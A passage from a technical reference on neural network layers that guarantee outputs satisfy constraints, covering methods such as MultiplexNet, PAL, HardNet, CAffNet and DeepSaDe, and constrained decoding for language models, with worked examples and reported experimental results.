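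Besides the linear layer and DRL, few methods for generating synthetic tables guarantee that records obey the rules. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2025) compares 35 methods and marks only these two as giving that guarantee. Each author helped develop at least one of the two layers.

### One output branch for each alternative

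*MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) accepted this class of requirements before DRL, which Stoian and Giunchiglia present as the first layer to enforce the class automatically. MultiplexNet builds the guarantee differently from DRL. It rewrites the requirement as a list of alternatives, each a set of inequalities that must all hold. The network has one output branch per alternative, and each branch can produce only values that satisfy its alternative.

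For the requirement "x ≥ 2, or x ≤ −2", the two branches are

h₁(z) = g(z) + 2 and h₂(z) = −g(−z) − 2,

where z is the raw output and g is a function that is never negative, such as ln(1 + eᶻ). A raw output of 1 becomes about 3.31 in the first branch and −2.31 in the second. The model also learns a probability for each branch. In the experiments, the training loss was a weighted average over all the branches. Whichever branch supplies the final output, that output satisfies one of the alternatives and therefore the requirement.

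Unlike DRL, MultiplexNet changes values that were already permitted. For example, a raw output of 3 becomes about 5.05 in the first branch. This is harmless if the network trains with the branches in place, because it learns to produce raw outputs that give the right results. But it makes the method unsuitable for correcting a network that has already been trained without them.

The number of branches is a more serious limitation. Ten either-or rules with two alternatives each can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and each consistent combination may need its own branch. DRL can also produce very large sets of rules in the worst case, but it doesn't have to list every combination.

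### Integrating over the permitted region

DRL and MultiplexNet return a single record at a time. In *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025) extend the idea behind SPL from labels to numbers with a layer, PAL, that instead returns a probability density. PAL takes a density q over the output numbers y, sets it to zero outside the permitted region and divides by Z, the total of q inside that region. SPL computes Z as a sum over label combinations, but PAL needs an integral because its outputs are continuous.

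Computing this integral afresh for every input would be slow. PAL avoids this by making q a polynomial in y whose coefficients come from the network. Take a single output y with the permitted intervals from the DRL example, 1 to 3 and 6 to 8, and let q(y) = a + by + cy², where a, b and c are now the coefficients. The integrals of 1, y and y² over the two intervals are 4, 18 and about 107.3, so

Z = 4a + 18b + 107.3c.

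The numbers 4, 18 and 107.3 depend only on the permitted region, so PAL computes them once before training. Each new input then requires only a weighted sum. The layer uses polynomials built from squares so that the density is never negative. For (y − 4)², which equals 16 − 8y + y², Z is 16 × 4 − 8 × 18 + 107.3 = 27.3.

In two or more dimensions, the region can have a complicated shape, so the software divides it into convex pieces and then into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A known formula gives the exact integral of a polynomial over a simplex from the polynomial's values at a limited number of points. The software can process many simplices at once on a graphics processor. The problem is still #P-hard in general, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. The work grows with the number of outputs, the degree of the polynomial and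 the complexity of the region.

The main test with real data used aerial videos of people, bikes and cars on the Stanford campus. The researchers marked buildings and other obstacles in two scenes by hand. Given five points from the start of a path, a network had to predict where the person or vehicle could be later. The researchers compared PAL with DeepSeaProbLog, which extends DeepProbLog to continuous numbers, and with a network that outputs a mixture of bell-shaped distributions.

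| Method | Scene 1: probability in forbidden areas | Scene 1: log-likelihood | Scene 2: probability in forbidden areas | Scene 2: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, best version | 0% | −2.08 | 0% | −2.09 |
| Mixture network, best version | 21% | −2.64 | 15% | −2.39 |
| DeepSeaProbLog | 49% | −3.87 | 36% | −3.61 |

Log-likelihood is higher when a model assigns more probability to the positions that actually occurred, so PAL was both compliant and more accurate. For some paths, the mixture network put up to 70% of the probability inside obstacles. DeepSeaProbLog did worse partly because its distribution had only one peak, which is a poor fit for a map with several possible routes.

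Because PAL produces a full distribution rather than a single corrected record, it can compute the probability of hitting a new obstacle by integrating that distribution over the obstacle's area. PAL also avoids concentrating outputs on the boundary. In the earlier example, DRL turns every raw value above 3 and below 4.5 into exactly 3, while PAL spreads probability over the permitted intervals.

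But both outputs in the campus experiment were map coordinates, so the integral had only two dimensions. Kurscheidt and colleagues separately tested the integration method in up to ten dimensions, on much simpler regions. DRL handled tables with up to 64 columns. PAL offers more information with the same guarantee for a position on a map, but only the layers that correct one number at a time have worked on data the size of a patient record with dozens of columns.

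## What if the requirement depends on the input or is not linear?

Most of the layers described so far process a fixed requirement once, before use. This is impractical when the requirement changes with every input. Min and Azizan (2024) point out in *HardNet* that the linear layer for synthetic records would have to repeat its elimination step for each new input.

### A permitted set that changes with the input

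Suppose a network sets the driving force of a vehicle, in kilonewtons. The force may be at most 12 − 0.4v at a measured speed of v metres per second. The brakes can supply at most 6 kilonewtons, so the force must also be at least −6. The permitted set S(x) is the interval from −6 to 12 − 0.4v. If the raw output is 5, the layer leaves it unchanged at 10 metres per second, where the limit is 8, and lowers it to 2 at 25 metres per second.

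The layer must be able to compute S(x) from x. That is easy here because the vehicle measures its speed. It is harder for a rule such as "stop if something is in front of the car" when x is a camera image. Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023) note in *DeepSaDe* that finding the pixels that show a moving object is itself a prediction task.

S(x) must also contain at least one output for every x. At 50 metres per second, the speed rule requires a force of at most −8, which the brakes can't deliver. A layer that applies the brake limit and then the speed rule would return −8, or −6 if it applied them in the opposite order. Either result breaks a rule, and the output doesn't indicate this. The designer has to rule out such inputs or provide a fallback.

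*Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, 2020) presents an early system of this kind. Its example is a controller that follows the car ahead. A program uses the measured distance, speeds and acceleration to compute the highest acceleration that would still let the car brake in time, assuming that the car ahead keeps its current acceleration. The network then produces two positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the lowest and highest permitted accelerations. The same method works for any region whose corners are known. The paper gives no experimental results for the controller.

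### Moving to the nearest permitted output

When a network has several outputs, the layer must also decide in which direction to move them. For a single linear inequality, a(x)·y ≤ b(x), the nearest permitted output has a simple formula:

L(y, x) = y − a(x) · max(0, a(x)·y − b(x)) / ‖a(x)‖².

The maximum is the amount by which y breaks the inequality, or zero if y is permitted. Dividing by the squared length of a(x) gives the size of the step needed.

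In an example from Min and Azizan, the first output must be at least x times the second, so a(x) = (−1, x) and b(x) = 0. Suppose the raw output is (3, 5) and x = 1. Then a·y = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, so the layer subtracts (−1, 1) and returns (4, 4). With x = 2, the same raw output breaks the inequality by 7, so the layer subtracts 7/5 × (−1, 2) and returns (4.4, 2.2). With x = 0.5, the raw output already meets the requirement, so the layer returns (3, 5) unchanged.

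No such formula exists in general for several inequalities at once, or for curved boundaries. The layer can instead use an optimisation solver to find the point in S(x) closest to the raw output. Min and Azizan call this version HardNet-Cvx. It works for any convex S(x), and existing software can compute gradients through the solution, so the network can train with the layer in place. However, the solver must run for every input, and the layer sends many raw outputs to the same boundary point, which can weaken the training signal.

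### Closed-form corrections for many inequalities

HardNet-Aff, the main method in *HardNet*, avoids the solver for requirements of the form l(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ u(x), in which each row of A(x) gives one quantity with a lower and an upper limit. Leaving out the x's, the correction is

L(y) = y + A⁺ [max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u)].

The bracket lists how much each quantity must change. The pseudoinverse matrix A⁺ converts these changes into the smallest change in y that produces them. Quantities outside their limits move exactly to the limit, and all others keep their values.

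Suppose the rules are y₁ ≤ 3 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4, and the raw output is (5, −2). This breaks the first rule but satisfies the second, since the sum is 3. HardNet lowers y₁ to 3 and keeps the sum at 3, so it returns (3, 0). The nearest permitted output is (3, −2), but HardNet does not return it because that would change the sum, and HardNet never changes a constrained quantity that is already within its limits.

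The method requires A(x) to have full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others, so there can be no more rows than outputs. Even a redundant rule can break the guarantee. With a single output and the rules y ≤ 3 and 2y ≤ 8, a raw output of 5 exceeds each limit by 2 (5 against 3, and 10 against 8). The pseudoinverse gives a compromise between the two corrections, and the result is 3.8, which breaks the first rule.

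CAffNet, the layer by Zhao and colleagues, removes this restriction. If the raw output breaks a rule, the layer goes through subsets of the inequalities that are no larger than the number of outputs. It treats each subset as a system of equations and moves the raw output onto the solutions, which produces a candidate. It then discards candidates that break any other inequality and returns the remaining one closest to the raw output. In the example, the candidates are 3 and 4, and only 3 satisfies both rules. Where the equations have more than one solution, a second trained network determines how far to move along the solutions.

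If S(x) isn't empty, at least one candidate always survives. A region with flat sides has corners, or it has edges or faces that extend forever. Each of these is described exactly by some subset of the inequalities, and moving onto such a corner, edge or face gives a permitted point.

The disadvantage is that m inequalities can have up to 2ᵐ − 1 subsets. A lighter version uses only single inequalities and the largest subsets, which is enough when the region has corners.

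Zhao and colleagues tested CAffNet on optimisation problems with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations. Counting each equation as two inequalities gives 11 inequalities and 1,023 subsets, or 473 in the lighter version. The networks learned to minimise an objective, so lower values are better. The comparison included IPOPT, a standard solver. The figures are averages over five runs, and the times are for a test set of 1,000 problems.

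| Method | Objective | Inequalities broken | Equations broken | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | −0.349 | 0% | 0% | 25.7 s |
| Network with soft penalty | −0.176 | 0% | 100% | 0.001 s |
| HardNet with soft penalty | −0.318 | 1.8% | 99.98% | 0.002 s |
| CAffNet | −0.343 | 0% | 0% | 1.30 s |
| CAffNet, lighter version | −0.343 | 0% | 0% | 0.71 s |

CAffNet came close to the solver's objective in about a twentieth of the time, but it was hundreds of times slower than HardNet. The problems also did not meet HardNet's assumptions, because eight rows are too many for five outputs. In Min and Azizan's own test, with 100 outputs, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, HardNet met every requirement. It reached an objective of −14.10 in 6.7 milliseconds, while the solver reached −14.28 in 1,182 milliseconds.

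In a second test, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to steer a simulated robot past three obstacles. They used a standard technique to turn a requirement on future positions into inequalities on the current command. The penalty-trained network and HardNet each broke 2.6% of the constraints and CAffNet broke none, but CAffNet's average cost was about twice as high. On the route the paper illustrates, the robots steered by the other two networks hit obstacles, while CAffNet's arrived near the goal. When the researchers added the correction only after training, the robot got stuck beside an obstacle.

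### Moving along a ray

If the designer knows a point strictly inside a convex permitted set, the layer can draw a straight line from it to the raw output and stop at the boundary. An earlier method called RAYEN does this. For linear inequalities aᵢ·y ≤ bᵢ and an interior point y₀, the fraction of the line that stays inside the set is

α = min(1, the smallest value of (bᵢ − aᵢ·y₀) / (aᵢ·(y − y₀))),

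taken over the inequalities whose left side grows along the line. Suppose two non-negative outputs may add up to at most 4, y₀ is (1, 1) and the raw output is (5, 3). The sum would grow by 6 along the line, but there is room for only 2, so α is 1/3 and the layer returns about (2.33, 1.67).

A raw output of (9, 5) lies on the same line and gives the same result. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) ensures that different raw outputs always give different results by multiplying the resulting distance from y₀ by a factor r. This factor rises towards 1 as the raw output moves away from y₀, but never reaches it. One of the paper's formulas is r = ε + (1 − ε)ρ/(ρ + λ), where ρ is the squared distance between y₀ and the raw output. With ε = 0.5 and λ = 5, the raw output (5, 3) has ρ = 20 and r = 0.9, which gives (2.2, 1.6), while (9, 5) gives about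 (2.29, 1.65).

However, the layer also moves outputs that were already permitted. For example, the raw output (2, 1) becomes about (1.58, 1). This makes the layer, like MultiplexNet, unsuitable for correcting a finished network. Its output also never quite reaches the boundary, so if the best answer lies there, the raw output has to keep growing to approach it.

The researchers tested the layer on two tasks, with five runs each. In the first, a network chose how to divide money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in any one. For this task, the Sharpe ratio measures average return relative to its variability. In the second, a network distributed ride-sharing vehicles among 150 zones. The comparison included DC3, which computes some outputs from the equations and reduces other violations in small steps. In the first task, DC3 and HardNet needed an additional correction at evaluation time.

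| Method | Sharpe ratio | Time | Demand served | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-point projection | 0.44 | 5.8 ms | 72% | 10.7 ms |
| DC3 | 0.25 | 8.4 ms | 84% | 17.2 ms |
| HardNet | 0.46 | 6.9 ms | 84% | 13.6 ms |
| RAYEN | 0.60 | 0.7 ms | 84% | 0.8 ms |
| Soft-Radial Projection | 0.70 | 0.8 ms | 84% | 0.9 ms |

Both ray methods were much faster than the others. Soft-Radial Projection had the best Sharpe ratio, but on the second task it did no better than three of the alternatives.

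Ray methods also work with curved convex sets, because a simple search along the ray finds the boundary. Sets that depend on the input are harder, because each input needs its own interior point. The ride-sharing task avoided this problem because the permitted set only grew or shrank in proportion as the fleet size changed over time, so the researchers could rescale it to a fixed set. For more irregular sets, *DiffSlack* (2026) describes Homeomorphic Projection, which trains a reversible network to map the set to a ball and then searches along the ball's radius.

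### Curved requirements: exact or to a tolerance

Some curved requirements have an exact correction of their own. Oh, Min and colleagues (2026), in *SOC-Net*, handle second-order cone constraints, which have the form

‖A(x)y + b(x)‖ ≤ c(x)·y + d(x).

For example, a robot finger pressing on an object slips if the sideways force exceeds the pressing force times a friction coefficient. Suppose the coefficient is 1, the raw pressing force is 3 and the raw sideways force is (4, 3), which has length 5. The layer sets both magnitudes to their average, 4, which shrinks the sideways force to (3.2, 2.4).

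Other constraints of this type require solving one equation in one unknown numerically. If the solver stops early, the correction is less accurate but the output is still permitted, because the layer turns any approximate solution into a point on the boundary. The guarantee assumes that each constraint has a solution and that the constraints are separable, meaning that a single output can achieve any combination of values that the constraints allow individually. Friction limits at separate contacts are separable. SOC-Net satisfied its constraints on every test input for contact forces and three-dimensional obstacle avoidance, and it was faster than the solver-based and iterative methods it was compared with.

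HardNet++, the method by Goertzen and colleagues, accepts a much wider range of nonlinear equations and inequalities, including ones whose permitted set isn't convex. It replaces the curved constraints with straight-line approximations at the current output, takes a cautious HardNet step and repeats. Let r(y) list the violations at y, and let J be the matrix of the constraints' slopes. Each step is

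yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(yₖ),

where a larger ε gives shorter steps.

Suppose a robot's position y on a line must be at least 2 away from an obstacle at 0, so y² ≥ 4. If the robot starts at 1 and ε = 11, the steps move it to 1.4, 1.70, 1.87 and 1.94. It gets closer to 2 but never reaches it. If it starts at exactly 0, it doesn't move, because the slope of y² is zero there.

The convergence theorem excludes such cases. Let V(y) = ½‖r(y)‖² be the total violation. The theorem requires the following:

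- The gradient of V changes by at most L times the distance moved.
- For some μ > 0 and all y, ½‖∇V(y)‖² ≥ μ(V(y) − V*), where V* is the lowest value of V. This prevents the gradient from vanishing anywhere else.
- The constraint functions are differentiable and change by at most G times the distance moved, for some finite G.
- ε is greater than L/2.
- At least one permitted output exists, so V* = 0.

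V then shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step. Enough steps bring the violation below any chosen tolerance, but no finite number guarantees zero. HardNet, CAffNet, the ray methods and SOC-Net satisfy the requirement exactly in one pass, apart from rounding error. HardNet++ satisfies it only to a tolerance, so it isn't a constraint layer by the definition at the start of this reference. If the remaining violation has a known bound, a designer can compensate by enforcing a slightly stricter inequality, but an equation can't be tightened in this way.

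Goertzen and colleagues tested HardNet++ on planning ten steps of a robot's path around an obstacle, with 50 outputs and 80 constraints. The layer ran 500 iterations for each plan. The table covers 100 starting positions.

| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost above the optimum | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |
| Largest error in the equations of motion | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
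| Largest violation of the control limits | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Largest violation of the obstacle rule | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

The plans were close to optimal, but some violations remained after 500 steps. The theorem doesn't seem to cover this experiment, which used ε = 0.3. The equations of motion contain differences between consecutive positions, which alone make L at least 2, so ε would have to be above 1 for the theorem to apply.

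### What a constrained network can still represent

The classical universal approximation theorem states that large enough neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. A constrained version shows that networks with the layer can still do this for any such function that meets the requirement.

The usual proof relies on the layer leaving permitted outputs unchanged and increasing the distance between any two outputs by at most a fixed factor. If that factor is 3, an unconstrained network within 0.01 of the target function will be within 0.03 after the correction. Oh and colleagues compute the factor from the coefficients of the constraints, and their theorem also requires the permitted set to change smoothly enough with the input. Soft-Radial Projection changes permitted outputs, so Schneider and Kuhn instead argue that every point strictly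 inside the set has its own raw output, and that points on the boundary have interior points arbitrarily close to them.

These theorems state only that suitable weights exist, not how much data is needed or whether training will find them. Min and Azizan's theorem covers nearest-point projection onto any convex set, but in the ride-sharing task above, projection served 72% of demand while the other methods served 84%. Zhao and colleagues also built CAffNet with a transformer in place of the simpler network. The same theorem applies to both versions and neither broke a constraint, but the transformer's average objective was worse, at −0.158 compared with −0.343 for the simpler network.

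### Rules for regions of the input

Some requirements apply only when the input is in a particular region, and they concern the order of the scores, not their values. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The original system looks up the advice in a two-gigabyte table, which is too large for many aircraft, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table. They also wrote ten safety requirements, one of which is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score if the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

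Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, built a layer that enforces nine of the ten. The exception limits the value of a score. The layer works in four steps:

1. It checks which regions contain the input and collects their ordering rules.
2. It looks for a set of comparisons that satisfies these rules, trying first those that keep the network's top choice.
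3. It checks that the comparisons don't form a circle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.
4. It rearranges the existing scores to fit.

Suppose the rule about the distant aircraft applies and the scores are 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, in the order listed above. "Clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The layer picks the comparison "clear of conflict above weak right" and returns 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500. "Weak left" remains the top choice.

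If no ordering satisfies the rules, the layer returns a special symbol instead of an answer. Suppose one rule puts A above B when x ≤ 0.5, and another puts B above A when x ≥ 0.5. The layer returns the symbol only when x = 0.5, where both rules apply. This makes the conflict visible, but an aircraft in flight still needs an instruction, so the designer should check the rules for conflicts beforehand.

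The layer also keeps the network's top choice whenever the requirement permits an ordering with that choice first. It can therefore make a correct prediction wrong only if the requirement forbids the correct answer.

Of the 45 networks, 36 originally broke at least one of their requirements. With the layer, all 45 met their requirements, and each input took 0.26 milliseconds longer. Leino and colleagues compared the layer with ART, a training method that tries to reduce a penalty for possible violations to zero. ART also made all 45 networks comply, but its accuracy was about 94%, compared with 100% for the layer. The test labels came from the original networks, so the 100% means that the layer never changed the top choice on the test inputs, not that the advice was always right.

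The method also works with larger networks. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the researchers required the five highest-scoring classes to belong to the same broader group. The original network broke this rule on about 98% of inputs. The layer removed every violation without reducing accuracy and took less than a millisecond per image. Finding a valid ordering is NP-complete in the worst case, but adding more rules had little effect on running time in the researchers' tests.

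### Putting the guarantee in the weights

DeepSaDe, a method by Goyal and colleagues, chooses the weights of the last layer so that no input within a given range can break the requirement, which means the network's output needs no correction. It computes limits on the values that can reach the last layer and passes the input features named in the requirement directly to that layer. A solver then looks for last-layer weights that satisfy the requirement for every value within the limits and fit as many training examples as possible. Ordinary training adjusts the earlier layers.

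Each change to the earlier layers can invalidate the guarantee, so DeepSaDe keeps only versions of the network saved immediately after a solver step. The guarantee covers only inputs within the chosen range, which usually comes from the training data. A constraint layer's guarantee still holds when the earlier layers change, and it is not limited to a range of inputs.

The experiments show that meeting a requirement on test data doesn't guarantee meeting it on other inputs. In one task, networks had to classify songs by the Beatles as rock or pop. Networks trained with soft penalties complied on 99.97% of the data, but a verification program found violations on inputs similar to 42% of the songs for one type of penalty and 29% for another. It found none for DeepSaDe.

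DeepSaDe took much longer to train and was sometimes less accurate. When networks read four handwritten digits whose sum had to exceed 10, DeepSaDe got all four right in 6.6% of cases, compared with 23.9% for an unconstrained network. Training took about 63 hours instead of 54 minutes. On a loan task, where applicants with a low salary and no credit history had to be refused, accuracy was practically the same as with penalties, at about 80%, but training took seven minutes instead of 45 seconds. Leino and colleagues' layer could enforce the loan rule on an existing network without retraining, so DeepSaDe makes most sense when the finished system can't include an extra correction step.

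## What changes when an output is produced step by step?

A language model writes text one piece at a time, and a robot controller chooses one action after another. A constraint layer for such a system has to act at every step, before the rest of the output exists. Checking each step on its own isn't enough, because a step that breaks no rule can lead to a state from which every continuation breaks one. For example, a car travelling at motorway speed two metres from a wall hasn't hit it yet, but can no longer avoid it.

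CASPER avoids such dead ends by compiling its rules backwards from the last variable. But a text can run to thousands of steps, each with tens of thousands of options, and a robot may run indefinitely, so text generation and robot control need other methods.

### Masking tokens

Language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program draws one. In constrained decoding, a parser follows the text as it grows and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero (masking), rescales the rest to add up to one, and draws from those.

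For simple requirements, the parser can be a finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives an automaton for texts that must contain the phrase "gets cold". It has one state for the start, one for when the last word was "gets", and one for when the phrase is complete. A text is valid if the automaton is in the third state when the text ends. Nested structures, such as the brackets in the data format JSON, need a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves, and a parser that remembers which brackets are open.

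Every allowed token has at least one valid continuation, so the text never reaches a dead end. The mask allows the end-of-text token only when the text is already valid.

The symbols of a grammar rarely match the model's tokens. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar with the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor. A model may write their first two letters as separate tokens, "b" and "v". The parser advances only when an operator is complete, so a second component, the lexer, has to record that all three operators are still possible and that "x" can't come next. A single token can also cover several symbols, such as a quotation mark and a closing brace. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that poor alignment between tokens and symbols can significantly reduce accuracy.

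*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a model is about to write "89,000" but the format allows only digits. The mask blocks the comma, and the model, forced into an unfamiliar continuation, writes "890000", which is a valid number but the wrong answer.

### When the text runs out of room

The guarantee covers only finished texts, but most systems stop after a fixed number of tokens. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can keep opening braces without ever closing them. Each brace is permitted because some longer text would close it, but the text is invalid if the model reaches the limit first. As far as they know, no widely used system guarantees a valid text within a given limit.

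To enforce a length limit, the program counts the remaining tokens. Suppose the limit is six tokens and the text so far is three opening brackets. A fourth would leave only two tokens for four closing brackets, so the mask must forbid it. The program finds such cases by working backwards from the limit. An automaton state is good at the last step if the text may end there, and good at any earlier step if some token leads from it to a state that is good at the next step.

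On 1,000 function-calling tasks with a limit of 128 tokens, ordinary masking produced valid JSON in about 95% of cases, and masking with the countdown did so in 100%. Generation was 8% slower with ordinary masking than with no constraint, and 10% slower with the countdown. The method needs a finite automaton, so it can't handle unlimited nesting, which a text of limited length can't contain anyway.

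### What the software enforces

A mask also guarantees only the parts of a requirement that the software implements. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas, which describe valid JSON, and tested six systems. The table covers a set of simple function calls and a set of hard schemas with 100 to 500 fields each. Google's Gemini, the sixth system, supported less than 1% of the hard schemas.

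| System | Function calls: valid output | Hard schemas: accepted | Hard schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | – | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 9% | 9% |

The first five rows used a small Llama model and the OpenAI row used OpenAI's own, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Timeouts count as failures and account for most of Outlines' low score. OpenAI's system rejected nearly all the hard schemas, but its output was valid for every one it accepted. XGrammar, by contrast, failed to compile something in only three of the 45 categories of schema features in an official test suite, but let invalid output through in 38. Guidance had compilation failures in 25 categories and let invalid output through in one. If the output must be guaranteed valid,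 rejecting a schema is better than letting invalid output through, because the user knows that the schema was rejected.

Speed also varied widely. On function calls, Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for unconstrained generation, because it fills in some of the text without running the model. Outlines took 30.3 milliseconds per token, plus 3.5 seconds to compile each schema.

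These figures are from January 2025, and the software has improved since. Many systems now let a model call outside tools, and each request can involve different tools and therefore a different grammar. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reuses the compiled parts that several grammars share and compiles other parts only when the text reaches them. The researchers report that it compiles grammars more than six times faster than earlier systems and adds almost no delay overall.

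### How masking distorts the probabilities

Suppose a model starts a text with A with probability 0.9 and with B with probability 0.1. After A, it goes on to a valid ending with probability 0.01. After B, it always does. Both letters can lead to a valid text, so the mask allows both, and 90% of the masked texts start with A. But if the model wrote freely and a program kept only the valid texts, the share starting with A would be

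0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that masking commits to a beginning even if the most probable texts with that beginning are invalid. The mask then forces one of the few valid endings, however low a probability the model assigns it.

In general, let p(y) be the model's probability for the next token y, and let Φ(y) be the probability that the model, writing freely after y, would finish with a valid text. The correct probability for y is

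p(y) · Φ(y) / (the sum of p · Φ over all allowed tokens).

Masking replaces Φ with 1 for every allowed token. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng et al., 2026) proves that this gives the correct probabilities only if Φ is the same for all allowed tokens. SPL avoids the problem because it divides once, by the total weight of all permitted outputs. Masking divides at every step by the total probability of the allowed tokens, and these totals differ from one text to another. In the example, the product of the totals is 0.01 for a text that starts with A and 1 for a text that starts with B.

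Nie and colleagues measured the distortion on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). It was 0.996 when Qwen3-8B generated balanced bracket strings of length 16. This case is extreme because the model would produce such a string unaided only about once in ten million attempts. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts, the distortion ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

The effect also occurs in ordinary prose. When Zhang and colleagues used masking to get a sentence ending in "in the park", the model wrote a garbled sentence about something else and added the phrase after the full stop.

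### Correcting the distortion

The simplest exact method is to let the model write freely and discard invalid texts. In the example, this takes about nine attempts per valid text, and in the bracket task it would take about ten million. Practical methods estimate Φ because computing it directly is generally infeasible. Nie and colleagues show that the computation is #P-hard for context-free grammars.

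Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns Φ from its own samples. It starts with Φ = 1 for all allowed tokens and lowers the estimate whenever a sample reveals invalid continuations. In the example, a single text that starts with A would show that 99% of the probability after A goes to invalid continuations, and the next text would have only an 8% chance of starting with A. In longer texts, each sample reveals only a small part of the possible continuations. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), the method can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

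Özgü and colleagues compared it with masking and with their own method, SHIM. SHIM trains a small regression model on 1,000 unconstrained texts to estimate Φ from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. The next table gives averages over 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct distribution, which is zero for a perfect match.

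| Method | Error | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 s |
| Grammar-aligned decoding, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 s |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 s |

With only 100 samples, grammar-aligned decoding beat masking on three of the 14 grammars. On a full SQL grammar, it took about 84 minutes to produce one text. SHIM changes only the probabilities of tokens that the mask already allows, so a bad estimate can't make a text invalid. There is less evidence on database queries, where SHIM was closer to the correct distribution than masking on three of four queries and further away on the fourth.

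Ctrl-G, by Zhang and colleagues, estimates Φ with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler language model that moves between hidden states and draws each token according to its current state. The researchers train it once on texts from the large model. The probability of a valid ending then depends only on the hidden state and the automaton's state, so a program can compute it for every pair of states by working backwards from the last position. Like the circuits in SPL, this calculation reuses intermediate results instead of listing every text. Ctrl-G multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the resulting estimate of Φ.

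The estimate for a token is zero if no valid ending remains, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how closely the small model matches the large one. If the small model estimated Φ(A) as 0.02 instead of 0.01, about 15% of texts would start with A instead of 8%, and all would still be valid. In a test that required sentences to contain given keywords, Ctrl-G included them every time. An earlier method that estimated Φ with a trained classifier did so 47% of the time.

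One weakness of Ctrl-G is that it needs a deterministic automaton, which is in only one state at a time and can therefore require very many states. For an SQL grammar, Dang and colleagues needed 57,263 states for a deterministic automaton over characters and 7,999 for a nondeterministic one, which can be in several states at once. The deterministic version over tokens ran out of memory. They extended the hidden Markov method to nondeterministic automata, but generation then took three to ten times as long as it did without constraints. They also kept several partial texts in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping the others. With eight texts, 69.1% of SQL queries returned the right result, compared with 67.2% when ordinary masking proposed the tokens. With a single text, masking did better, at 59.8% compared with 56.2%.

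Locally constrained resampling, from Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, corrects a whole text at once:

1. The model writes a text without constraints.
2. For each position, a program computes the probability of every possible token, given the rest of that text. Treating the positions as independent gives a simple distribution centred on the original text.
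3. A circuit conditions this distribution on the requirement, as in SPL, and draws a valid text from it.
4. After several such draws, the program weights each valid text to correct for the difference between the simple distribution and the model's own, and picks one according to the weights.

All the candidates are valid, so the result is too. On 12 by 12 Warcraft maps, the method raised the share of optimal paths from 62.0% to 78.1% and the share of valid ones from 76.6% to 100%. It also solved every Sudoku in a test with ten empty cells per board, while GPT-4o mini solved 45%. That comparison shows little about the language model, because a proper Sudoku has only one solution, so the constraints alone determine it.

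In a test with banned words, Llama 3 8B was given prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. With no constraint, it produced at least one toxic continuation in 38.3% of cases. Masking the banned words reduced this to 32.4%, and resampling with the same list reduced it to 28.0%. A sentence that leads up to an insult is usually still hostile when the mask removes only the last word.

*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask in place instead of changing the sampling. It bases the reward on the complete text, so the model can learn which allowed tokens lead to good texts.

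### Effects on reasoning

Several studies found that models reason less well when they have to answer in a fixed format, and many researchers attributed this to the mask. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of the mask separately from the effect of the instruction. Across six open models, asking for a format such as JSON or LaTeX lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and reformat the answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy, or improved, when asked for a format. However, one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, dropped 59 points on mathematics problems when its output had to follow an XML grammar.

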